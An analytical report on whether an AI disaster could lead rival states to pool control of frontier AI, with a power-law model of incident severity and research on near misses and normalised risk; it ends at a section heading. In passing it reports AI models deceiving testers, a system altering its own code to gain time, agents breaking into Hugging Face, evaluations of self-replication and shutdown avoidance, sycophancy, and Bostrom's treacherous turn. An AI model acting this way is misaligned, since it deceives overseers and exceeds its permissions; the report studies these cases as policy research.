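# The severity dilemma: could an AI catastrophe lead rival states to share control of frontier AI in time?

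## What the severity dilemma is and what pooling would require

The severity dilemma is an argument about whether an AI disaster could lead rival governments to share control of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Many people expect states such as the United States and China to keep frontier development (training and improving these systems) in national hands until something goes badly wrong. But a small disaster may change nothing, and one large enough to change a great deal may come too late or leave no one able to act on it.

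In this report, states share control, or pool it, when they make decisions about frontier AI development jointly and no single state can override those decisions. Weaker cooperation, such as exchanging information, is not pooling. The argument against expecting a disaster to lead to pooling has three premises.

1. Rival states will not pool frontier development unless a shock above a certain severity pushes them to it.
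2. States absorb the shocks below that severity. They repair the damage, perhaps pass a rule, and go on as before, so that small shocks do not add up to a large one.
3. Shocks above that severity arrive when action can no longer help, or they disable the governments that would have to act.

If all three hold, no disaster leads to pooling in time. Severity means the size of the harm, in deaths, economic loss or lost control. The trigger threshold is the lowest severity at which rival governments would agree to pooling. The upper limit is the severity beyond which pooling no longer helps. The dilemma is the claim that the trigger threshold is at or above the upper limit.

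Whether that is so depends on the three premises, which are all empirical and call for different kinds of evidence. The need for a shock is a claim about present-day politics. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) gives it some support. The US government had just used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable, a new Anthropic model, three days after its release. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The essay argues that one model is not the problem, and that any real solution needs collective action, which it considers impossible at present. That is a weaker claim than saying collective action is impossible without a disaster, and it gives no reason to think that a disaster would help.

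The claim that states absorb small shocks is about institutions and their memory, and it can be tested against the history of industrial accidents. The third premise combines a claim about AI with a claim about governments. The first concerns how capable a system must be to do harm on the required scale, and whether people could still correct, contain or shut down a system that capable. If they could not, they would have lost control of it. The second concerns whether governments could still act after such harm, and they might be unable to even if every AI system stayed obedient. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that argues against waiting for a disaster, suggests that a severe pandemic engineered with AI help could overburden society while hardly slowing frontier development. Governments would then be occupied with managing the harm and could miss the period in which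 they could have acted.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to decision-makers. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the first use of the term in AI safety writing, and the phrase appears in his *What failure looks like* (2019), which already describes much of the severity dilemma. Christiano imagines an economy full of AI systems that occasionally fail badly, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. People understand the general danger but not its size, and precautions are expensive, so society may not respond until there is a clear warning shot. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, medium-sized warning shots may never come.

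Nick Beckstead had used the term four years earlier in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post about pandemics, nuclear weapons and advanced AI. He thanks Christiano for reviewing the draft. AISafety.info's claim is true only of writing devoted to AI.

Beckstead had in mind an event that kills hundreds of millions of people and frightens the survivors into preparing for something worse. He doubted that it would prepare them well, because reactions to disasters tend to be too specific. People still cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, but it hardly prepared anyone for nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann objected in the comments that a disaster caused by a failure of coordination might teach people to coordinate in general. Beckstead was not persuaded, because such failures probably played a large part in many terrible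 wars, and those wars did little to help states coordinate on climate change. If he is right, an AI attack on a power grid would teach governments to protect power grids rather than to share control of frontier AI.

Later writers disagree about how much harm a warning shot has to do. *Warning shot*, an entry in an online effective altruism encyclopaedia, uses the term only for a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book. AISafety.info also records a broad sense that includes an AI system trying to break out of its safeguards and doing no harm. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) requires a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend) that falls short of an existential disaster.

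They also disagree about how many minds the event must change. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, an online discussion, opens with the requirement that a warning shot change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who now dismiss existential risk from AI. One participant replied that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about worse pandemics, and that by this standard the world might never see a warning shot for any existential risk. He expected a series of smaller scandals, such as AI assistants threatening their users and AI employees embezzling funds, to convince most people that there was a serious problem.

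Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, judged warning shots by their effect on governments rather than on sceptics. He called one convincing if more than 50 per cent of policy-makers want to stop AI development. He also distinguished extinction from the point of no return, after which no available action prevents the final catastrophe. A useful warning shot has to come before that point, which people could pass contentedly, without noticing. When he asked a researcher what event would change their mind, the answer was an AI taking control of a data centre, which Charbel-Raphaël thought would probably be too late. He conceded that this was one researcher, but he also cited a study by the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The finding that would have divided them most was an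 evaluation group's discovery of an AI able to replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. By Charbel-Raphaël's account, even that would have raised the sceptics' estimated probability of doom only from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The 50 per cent test is useful because someone could in principle run it as a survey, but it does not measure readiness for pooling. Depending on who is counted, a majority in Washington might pass it without one in Beijing. Policy-makers may want everyone to stop but refuse to stop first. A state could also pool control without wanting to stop, by joining a shared programme that continues development.

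Severity is also only part of what makes an event persuasive. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions. The event must be likely to happen and must come early enough; people must find it visceral, sudden and unexpected; they must blame AI for it; the blame must turn into hostility to further development rather than enthusiasm for AI defences; and a worked-out policy must be ready for governments to adopt. The size of the harm matters mainly because it affects how visceral the event is, so the trigger threshold cannot be a fixed number of deaths. A smaller event with a clear culprit and a draft treaty ready might persuade states when a larger event whose cause was unclear could not, and much of the case for preparation rests on that possibility.

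### From exchanging information to joint control

Governments can respond to a shared danger in many ways while each keeps control of its own AI industry. Six steps lead from the weakest cooperation to pooling, each requiring more of a state than the one before.

| Step | What states agree to do | What each state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Share research on risks, test methods and past failures | Some secrecy, in amounts it chooses itself |
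| Notifying accidents | Tell the others promptly when a serious incident occurs | The option of hiding a failure |
| Common standards | Hold developers at home to the same safety requirements | The freedom to attract developers with laxer rules |
| Inspection | Let outsiders into data centres and laboratories to check | Secrecy about its capabilities, and the last word on its own compliance |
| Agreed limits | Cap or halt certain kinds of training | The chance to pull ahead beyond the limit, for as long as it stays in the agreement |
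| Joint control of development | Let a common body decide what anyone trains, and when | The decision itself, including any right to resume alone |

Domestic regulation does not count as pooling, because a government that licenses its own AI companies, or orders one of them to withdraw a model, has not given another state any control over them.

Agreed limits are easy to confuse with joint control, and the clearest case is a halt to AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that states first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI and restrict it on demand, and later use it for a worldwide moratorium. Barnett and Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants such a halt. The moratorium is an agreed limit if each government may withdraw from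 it, but it is pooling if only a common body may lift it, even though nobody is developing frontier AI. Two of the paper's other futures also involve control of AI across borders, but neither is pooling: a US national project that tries to establish American control over AI development everywhere, and a standoff in which states threaten sabotage to slow each other down.

The early steps towards pooling, such as exchanging information and reporting accidents, are the most likely to follow a disaster, but they are poor evidence that the later steps will follow because they barely affect which rival is ahead. A government that reports an accident loses face but keeps its lead. Common standards also have little effect on the ranking if they burden both sides equally. Inspection, however, exposes what the rivals are competing over, and limits and joint control change who can win. The later steps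 can also be harder to reverse. A state that regrets an information exchange can stop sending information and be more or less where it was, but a state that has put its chips and best researchers under a common body may be unable to rebuild a national programme before a rival does.

A notification agreement may also reduce the pressure for later steps. Governments may sign it precisely because it does not restrict frontier development, and they can then tell their voters that they have acted.

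The measures higher on the list depend on the lower ones. States cannot enforce limits they have no means of checking, and inspectors need a common standard to inspect against. If a large shock fails to produce even prompt notification of accidents, joint control after a similar shock looks very unlikely. Success with the lower measures, however, would be only weak evidence about whether states would accept joint control.

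### The "Chernobyl-scale" remark

The best-known statement of the hope that a disaster will help comes from an unnamed chief executive of an AI company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has described their conversation several times, including in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a press interview. He said the executive called the competition an arms race that no single company could leave. The executive thought only government could end it, by insisting on effective regulation, and did not expect that to happen without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster".

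Russell went further in later accounts. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that for this executive such a disaster would be the best case because it "would get governments to regulate" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes a mid-2026 podcast interview in which Russell gave the reasoning that if government stays out, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe follows. The executive was therefore comparing two bad futures, and one can agree with his ranking without thinking that the better one is likely.

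When Nils Gilman asked what such a disaster might look like in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell gave the examples of an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity or halts its banking for weeks, killing people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. He put the toll of Chernobyl at about 4,000 lives and roughly a trillion dollars, and that of COVID-19 at 20 million lives and 16 trillion dollars. By those figures, the pandemic was 5,000 times as deadly as Chernobyl and 16 times as costly. The term "Chernobyl-scale" is therefore unclear unless the measure is specified, since a cyberattack could easily cause a trillion dollars in losses but far fewer than 4,000 deaths.

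The story is weak evidence. It is one person's opinion, reported secondhand, and nobody outside the conversation can check the wording or ask what he meant. Gilman goes too far in treating it as the settled conclusion of the industry's leaders. Russell does say that other chief executives have told him similar things in private, but he describes them as wishing they could stop, not as predicting disasters.

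The executive was talking about regulation to stop a race between companies, and a single government can end such a race among the companies under its authority. Russell also proposes regulation. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, from September 2026, he asks that AI systems meet safety conditions before release, as aircraft and medicines must. Neither man, in these accounts, claims that a disaster would lead Washington and Beijing to hand control to a common body. A frightened government could regulate its own companies strictly and still race a rival state.

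### Four positions

The chief executive's view of regulation, extended to pooling, is that a large disaster is the best realistic hope. This assumes that governments need a shock, and that some shock could be both large enough to make them act and small enough to leave them able to.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argue that any AI disaster people survive would come from an AI much weaker than the one to fear, and so might well not lead to measures against superintelligence. Soares drew a similar lesson from the response to COVID-19 in an earlier post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*.

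**Smaller incidents can build control gradually.** Those who hold this view rely on regulatory ratcheting, in which each successive accident adds rules that governments seldom withdraw. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expresses doubts about any single event but allows that effective governance might come in many steps, including warning shots. Pooling would require rules to accumulate between rival states as well as within each of them.

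**Governments do not need a disaster to act**, according to the AI researcher David Krueger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives a reason to doubt that events are what persuade people. Its writer found ChatGPT alarming because years of earlier thought had already settled what a talking computer would mean. Barnett and Scher's proposal is similar but more cautious. They would build the Off Switch before the political will exists, and it would be useful whether that will came from argument or from an accident.

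## A simple model of the gap between too small and too large

The chance that a disaster is large enough but not too large depends on the gap between the trigger threshold and the upper limit. This report illustrates the relationship with a simple model of its own, which uses numbers from other kinds of disaster because AI has not yet caused one on that scale.

Let T be the trigger threshold and C the upper limit, both on the same scale, such as deaths. Only incidents in the severity window, at or above T and below C, can lead rival states to share control of frontier AI in time. If C is at or below T, the window is empty and the dilemma holds.

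A threshold like T also appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to advanced AI as a game between rivals. It predicts that a warning shot will do little to affect the race unless it is severe enough to change what the players stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading regulators to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

If C is above T, the outcome depends on how large the first big incident happens to be. Suppose that severities follow a power law, and let m be the smallest harm that counts as an incident. The share of incidents that are of size x or larger is then

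(m/x)^a.

The exponent a determines how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. With a = 1, incidents at least ten times as large are a tenth as common. With a = 0.5 they are about a third as common, so very large incidents make up more of the total.

By this formula, a share (m/T)^a of all incidents reach T, and a share (m/C)^a reach C. Dividing the share that reach C by the share that reach T gives (T/C)^a, the proportion of sufficiently large incidents that turn out to be too large. The smallest size m cancels out. If the size of each incident is independent of the ones before it, the same proportion applies to the first incident that reaches T, which therefore stays below C with probability

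1 − (T/C)^a.

With a = 0.5, this chance is about 29 per cent if C is twice T, 68 per cent if it is ten times T, and 90 per cent if it is a hundred times T. With a = 1, it is 50, 90 and 99 per cent. So even if the window exists, an incident can easily overshoot it. Suppose governments would agree to pooling after 10,000 deaths but could no longer act after 20,000. With a = 0.5, the first incident to kill at least 10,000 people would have about a 70 per cent chance of killing at least 20,000.

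Many smaller incidents will probably come before the first one that reaches T. If T is 10,000 times m and a is 0.5, the share of incidents that reach T is (1/10,000)^0.5, or 1 per cent, so on average 99 smaller incidents precede the first large one. The number varies widely around that average, with a 1 per cent chance that the first incident reaches T and a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 99 does. If a is 1, one incident in 10,000 reaches T, and an average of 9,999 smaller ones come before it. A lower exponent means fewer small incidents before the first large one, but a greater risk that the large one is too large.

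### Exponents from other disasters

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) borrowed exponents in the same way in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They used an exponent of 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, and 0.41 for wars, to estimate the risk that bioweapons cause human extinction. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

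Researchers define the exponent differently. For wars, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates an estimate of 1.53 from *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018). That exponent describes the density, meaning the relative frequency of wars of a given size. The model uses the frequency of wars of that size or larger, for which the exponent is lower by one, so a is 0.53. For pandemic deaths, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) reports a tail parameter of 1.62, but defines it as 1/a, so a is 0.62. Setting a to 1.53 or 1.62 would give a 97 or 98 per cent chance of landing in a tenfold window, when the correct figures are 70 and 76 per cent.

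*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports *a* directly, at about 0.55, for the cost of nuclear accidents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) finds a density exponent of 1.74 for cyber incidents, so *a* is one less, 0.74. (One of its equations has 10 to the power of −1.74, but the answer given, 0.183, corresponds to a power of −0.74.) This value of *a* is close to the 0.7 that *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach.

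The last three columns give the chance that the first incident to reach T stays below C.

| Source | Measure of severity | Data behind the estimate | a | C = 2T | C = 10T | C = 100T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Battle deaths | 51 wars with at least 7,061 | 0.53 | 31% | 70% | 91% |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Cost of nuclear accidents | 59 accidents after 1980 costing over $20 million | 0.55 | 32% | 72% | 92% |
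| Cirillo and Taleb | Pandemic deaths | About 25 outbreaks with over 200,000 | 0.62 | 35% | 76% | 94% |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organisations claiming on cyber insurance, weighted by year | A set of over 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | 40% | 82% | 97% |

The model's result is fairly robust to errors in the exponent, a, but depends heavily on the width of the window, C/T, which no one has measured. In a tenfold window, the four exponents give chances between 70 and 82 per cent, and even the 0.41 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for wars gives 61 per cent. Widening the window from twofold to a hundredfold raises the chance by more than 55 points for each of the four exponents. The exponent matters more in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own calculation, which extrapolates from a single death to 5 billion. Replacing 0.41 with 0.53 there would cut the share of wars that kill at least 5 billion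 people about fifteenfold.

An exponent near 1 is also possible. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that disasters with a death rate of 10 per cent happen about once every five centuries, and those with a death rate of 1 per cent about twice a century. If each rate includes all deadlier disasters too, a is 1.

All of these estimates rest on small samples. For pandemics, the range within one standard error of *a* is 0.47 to 0.91. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that distributions with thinner tails could explain them equally well. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out such a distribution for cyber incidents either, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that two kinds of tail were statistically indistinguishable. A thinner tail would make the first large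 incident less likely to overshoot a wide window, so the power law is a cautious assumption in that respect.

None of these exponents transfers directly to AI, because each reflects how one kind of harm grows. Wars grow as states join them or refuse to stop fighting, and epidemics grow by contagion. A reactor can release only the radioactive material it holds, and a cyberattack spreads through software that its victims share. If an AI disaster took the form of an epidemic or a cyberattack, the matching exponent would be a reasonable first guess. None of the exponents would match a disaster caused by an AI system that resisted being shut down.

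Data on AI incidents cannot yet supply the exponent or the ratio of C to T, partly because so few of the incidents are severe. In an analysis of self-driving vehicles, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of incidents were rated negligible or minor. The available scales are also too crude. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, use a database of 1,498 incidents rated on ten kinds of harm. The ratings rank incidents without showing how much worse one is than another, so neither value can be calculated from them. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 language models and found that a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them, but its scale has a fixed top, which rules out conclusions about extreme cases. *RiskNet* (2026) found a heavy tail in the number of news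 reports per AI incident, but that number measures attention rather than harm.

More data of this kind might not help much. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot list the events that might happen with frontier AI, which they would need to do before assigning probabilities. They warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, and propose that teams write detailed disaster scenarios for insurance underwriters to price. That could produce rough estimates of how severe particular AI disasters would be, but it would not show how governments would respond to them.

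### What breaks the model

T can rise if governments get used to AI incidents or fall if they prepare for one. If each of 99 small incidents raised T by 1 per cent, T would end up about 2.7 times as high. With a = 0.5, a tenfold window would shrink to less than fourfold, and the chance of landing in it would drop from 68 to 48 per cent. If preparation halved T instead, the chance would rise to 78 per cent. The first sufficiently large incident would also come sooner on average, after about 70 smaller ones.

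C can fall as capable AI spreads, but the model does not include time and so cannot show this. Suppose there were 25 incidents a year and C halved every year. A tenfold window would close after 3.3 years, before the 99 incidents had occurred, which would take about four years. The odds would then be much worse than the formula suggests, even though the window was wide at the start.

Using a power law also means assuming that large incidents are scaled-up versions of small ones. *Dragon-kings* (2012) argues that the largest events in some systems come from amplifying mechanisms that don't fully operate in smaller events. Wheatley and colleagues found evidence of this in radiation releases from nuclear sites. The four largest of the 15 releases they used (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident in 1957) formed a cluster well above what the others would predict,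 perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain point. They found weaker evidence of the same pattern in financial losses.

Loss of control over an AI system could be an amplifying mechanism of this sort. If it caused a quarter of the incidents that reached T to continue past C, the 68 per cent chance would fall to about 51. Other mechanisms can limit an incident's growth. Henderson and colleagues point to the NotPetya malware attack, when companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers as word spread. Both effects would be hard to foresee. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies sudden jumps past a threshold and cautions that knowing how an AI system's parameters vary does not automatically reveal how its catastrophic risks are distributed.

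T and C may not fit on one scale. Deaths or economic loss may persuade governments to pool control, while loss of control may make pooling useless, and an AI system could escape control without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes that need not share a scale and that deaths alone cannot measure.

Even when disasters can be compared on a single scale, the answer depends on which scale is used. As an illustration, we can assume that a disaster the size of Chernobyl would be just large enough to bring about pooling and one the size of COVID-19 would be just too large. On Stuart Russell's figures for the two, the window is 5,000-fold in deaths and sixteenfold in money. With a = 0.5, the chance of landing in the window is about 99 per cent if severity is measured in deaths and 75 per cent if it is measured in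 money.

The assumption that incidents are independent fits wars surprisingly well. Clauset could not distinguish the record of wars from 1823 to 2003 from independent draws from one unchanging distribution, even though the period includes two world wars and states' later efforts to prevent a third. He estimates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century to count as statistical evidence of a change.

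Nuclear accidents do not fit the assumption. Wheatley and colleagues found that around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median loss became about 3.5 times smaller, while the tail of the distribution became much heavier. They think better safety and fuller reporting of small events both contributed. This resembles Christiano's worry that medium-sized warning shots may never come. If AI developers responded to early incidents in the same way, a would fall, and the first incident to reach T would be more likely to overshoot. AI incidents may also come in clusters, since many organisations run copies of the same model and share its flaws.

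Finally, the model leaves out any lasting effects of small incidents, including the rules that governments pass after them. It therefore assumes the dilemma's second premise, that small shocks do not add up to a large one. With a = 0.5 and T = 10,000m, the average incident below T has a size of 100m, so the 99 that occur on average before the first large one do 9,900m of harm in total, almost T. If governments reacted to accumulated harm as they would to a single incident of the same size, the small incidents would, on average, have brought them almost to the trigger threshold by the time the first large one arrived.

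Rules for AI incidents seldom require anyone to add incidents together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining several. The paper's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One such image might rate 2 or 3 on the paper's severity scale, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5. European financial regulation already requires firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

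## Why moderate AI incidents may be treated as ordinary accidents

Small incidents can add up to a case for shared control only if people see them as signs of a larger problem, and the dilemma's second premise is that they will not. A moderate AI incident, one that kills few people or none and costs at most a few billion dollars, looks much like other industrial accidents, which governments and companies have routines for handling. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a warning shot as a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe, since what alarms one engineer can look to another like a minor bug with an easy patch. Research on other hazards gives several reasons to expect people to treat moderate incidents as minor, though the evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

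### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one saved only by luck. Participants gave the manager of the near miss ratings similar to the successful manager's, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

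*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for business readers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes another experiment, in which participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide for themselves whether to drive on when a severe dust storm was forecast. They knew the storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 per cent of that half drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

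Both groups agreed that the risk was 40 per cent. The earlier escapes changed how dangerous the storm felt but not the probability people stated, so better risk estimates might not undo the effect. Officials could accept an expert's figure for the chance of an AI disaster and still feel safer after each incident that caused no harm.

How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near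 miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". An AI developer that catches a model trying to escape from a test environment has an obvious interest in presenting the incident as a resilient near miss, in which the safeguards worked.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a similar pattern after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, when residents who had suffered little damage expected little damage from later shocks. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of farm safety, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more cautious and some in which they made them less cautious. Reactions also depend on temperament. *A Polytomous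 Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used answers from 298 people to build a scale of how readily someone sees a near miss as a sign of vulnerability, and the scale predicted their reactions to a new scenario.

This evidence concerns individuals, and nobody has shown that states as a whole react as the rover's drivers did. Governments also employ accident investigators to keep near misses from being mistaken for successes.

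### Getting used to danger

Organisations can also get used to things going wrong. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals on flights since 1981, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they recognised a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the higher risk, studied the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The next instance of damage then looked like something they already understood.

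Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules and did not knowingly risk lives. AI developers could come to accept failures in the same way without being reckless. If a model ignores its instructions in one test out of a hundred, they might at first expect someone to explain it, and a year later treat it as a known error rate.

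Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, so we cannot infer from her study how often tolerated faults lead to one. Data from other missions do lend it some support. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Madsen examined anomalies over two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were more likely to report near misses when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. If AI companies behave similarly, competition will reduce the number of near misses that governments hear about.

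The public also gets used to repeated events. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly Americans stop commenting on unusual temperatures by comparing weekly temperatures in each county of the continental United States with discussion of the weather in more than 2 billion social media posts. People remarked on extreme temperatures at first, but much less once the same weather had recurred for a few years. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* summarizes the result by saying that people's sense of normal weather adjusts over about five years.

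Moore and colleagues found that extreme temperatures continued to make social media posts more negative even after people had stopped finding them remarkable. If people respond to AI incidents the same way, the incidents could drop out of the news while people continued to dislike AI, and a government that wanted to act later could draw on that dislike.

The comparison with weather is imperfect because everyone in a county feels a heatwave, while most people will never experience a particular AI incident. AI may also change too fast for people to adjust their sense of what is normal over five years. An incident ten times as deadly as any in the previous five years would still stand out.

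### Specific repairs and convenient culprits

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which did not fail again. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its 2003 report to the parallels with Challenger. Investigators had already criticised the way NASA made decisions in 1986, but that was much harder to fix than the joint.

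Even the repair made after an AI incident may be superficial. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contrasts AI developers with the engineers who investigated the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. The engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and NASA later built spacecraft that reached the moon. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

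OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT partly to a change in training that rewarded answers users had liked. This explains the mistake in training but not what the model learned from it. A company can correct such a mistake and truthfully report that it has fixed the fault, and a government that hears this has little reason to ask whether other systems might fail in the same way.

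People also tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing, and criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been looking at her phone.

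Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar tendency in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues therefore expected the public to underreact to faulty AI. The effect could be common, because most AI systems in ordinary use involve a person who could have checked the output.

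Soares and Yudkowsky imagine the same thing happening after a much larger disaster, in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse, and that they now had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would have refused.

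### "The smarter, the safer"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described where that reasoning could lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, AI systems spread through the economy and mostly work well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Some people call for regulation and others for more intelligent systems, and development continues. Smarter cars then have fewer accidents and smarter drones kill fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes, from good data, that making an AI smarter makes it safer. When researchers finally build a highly capable general system, it also behaves well in every test, because it has understood that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

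The people in this story make a reasonable inference but apply it too widely. More intelligence does prevent accidents caused by poor judgement, but a system with good judgement can still cause harm if it has different aims. A record of only poor judgement accidents gives no information about that risk.

The real record has been less reassuring than the one in Bostrom's story. Researchers have caught capable models deceiving the people testing them, and developers have published some of these findings themselves. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same online supplement as the Apollo example, lists several cases, including OpenAI's o1 model lying to researchers and a system from the company Sakana that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. People used to say that such events would serve as warnings, but Soares and Yudkowsky think the world did nothing about them.

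Soares and Yudkowsky use the Lemoine effect to explain why people may ignore warnings about AI. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He was ridiculed, and on the evidence of the time he was probably wrong. According to the Lemoine effect, the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise every alarm about AI, and does so too early. Others rightly dismiss the alarm but then get used to dismissing it, so anyone who raises the same concern about a later system sounds like the person who was wrong before. Science fiction treats a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, but Soares and Yudkowsky say that in reality society first crosses "a dull reddish-brown line" and gets used to ignoring it as it slowly turns redder.

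The Lemoine effect differs from simple habituation because it depends on reputation. An expert may notice the danger but keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. The account is plausible, but Soares and Yudkowsky support it with examples rather than a test, and their claim that it applies to all alarms is too strong. In 2019 many researchers mocked OpenAI for holding back its GPT-2 language model as too dangerous to release. That mockery did not stop people from raising the idea of a dangerous model again. Seven years later the US government thought Anthropic's Fable dangerous enough to keep from foreigners, although it chose national rather than shared control.

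In other fields, false alarms do not always make people ignore later warnings. Dillon cites a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, when the storm went to North Carolina instead. The false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. Most of the AI examples also had no victims, unlike the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A weak reaction to a laboratory finding is a poor guide to how people will react to real damage.

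### A cyberattack as a warning shot

A 2026 essay sets out eight conditions for a successful warning shot and applies them to a cyberattack in which AI helps knock out a service people depend on.

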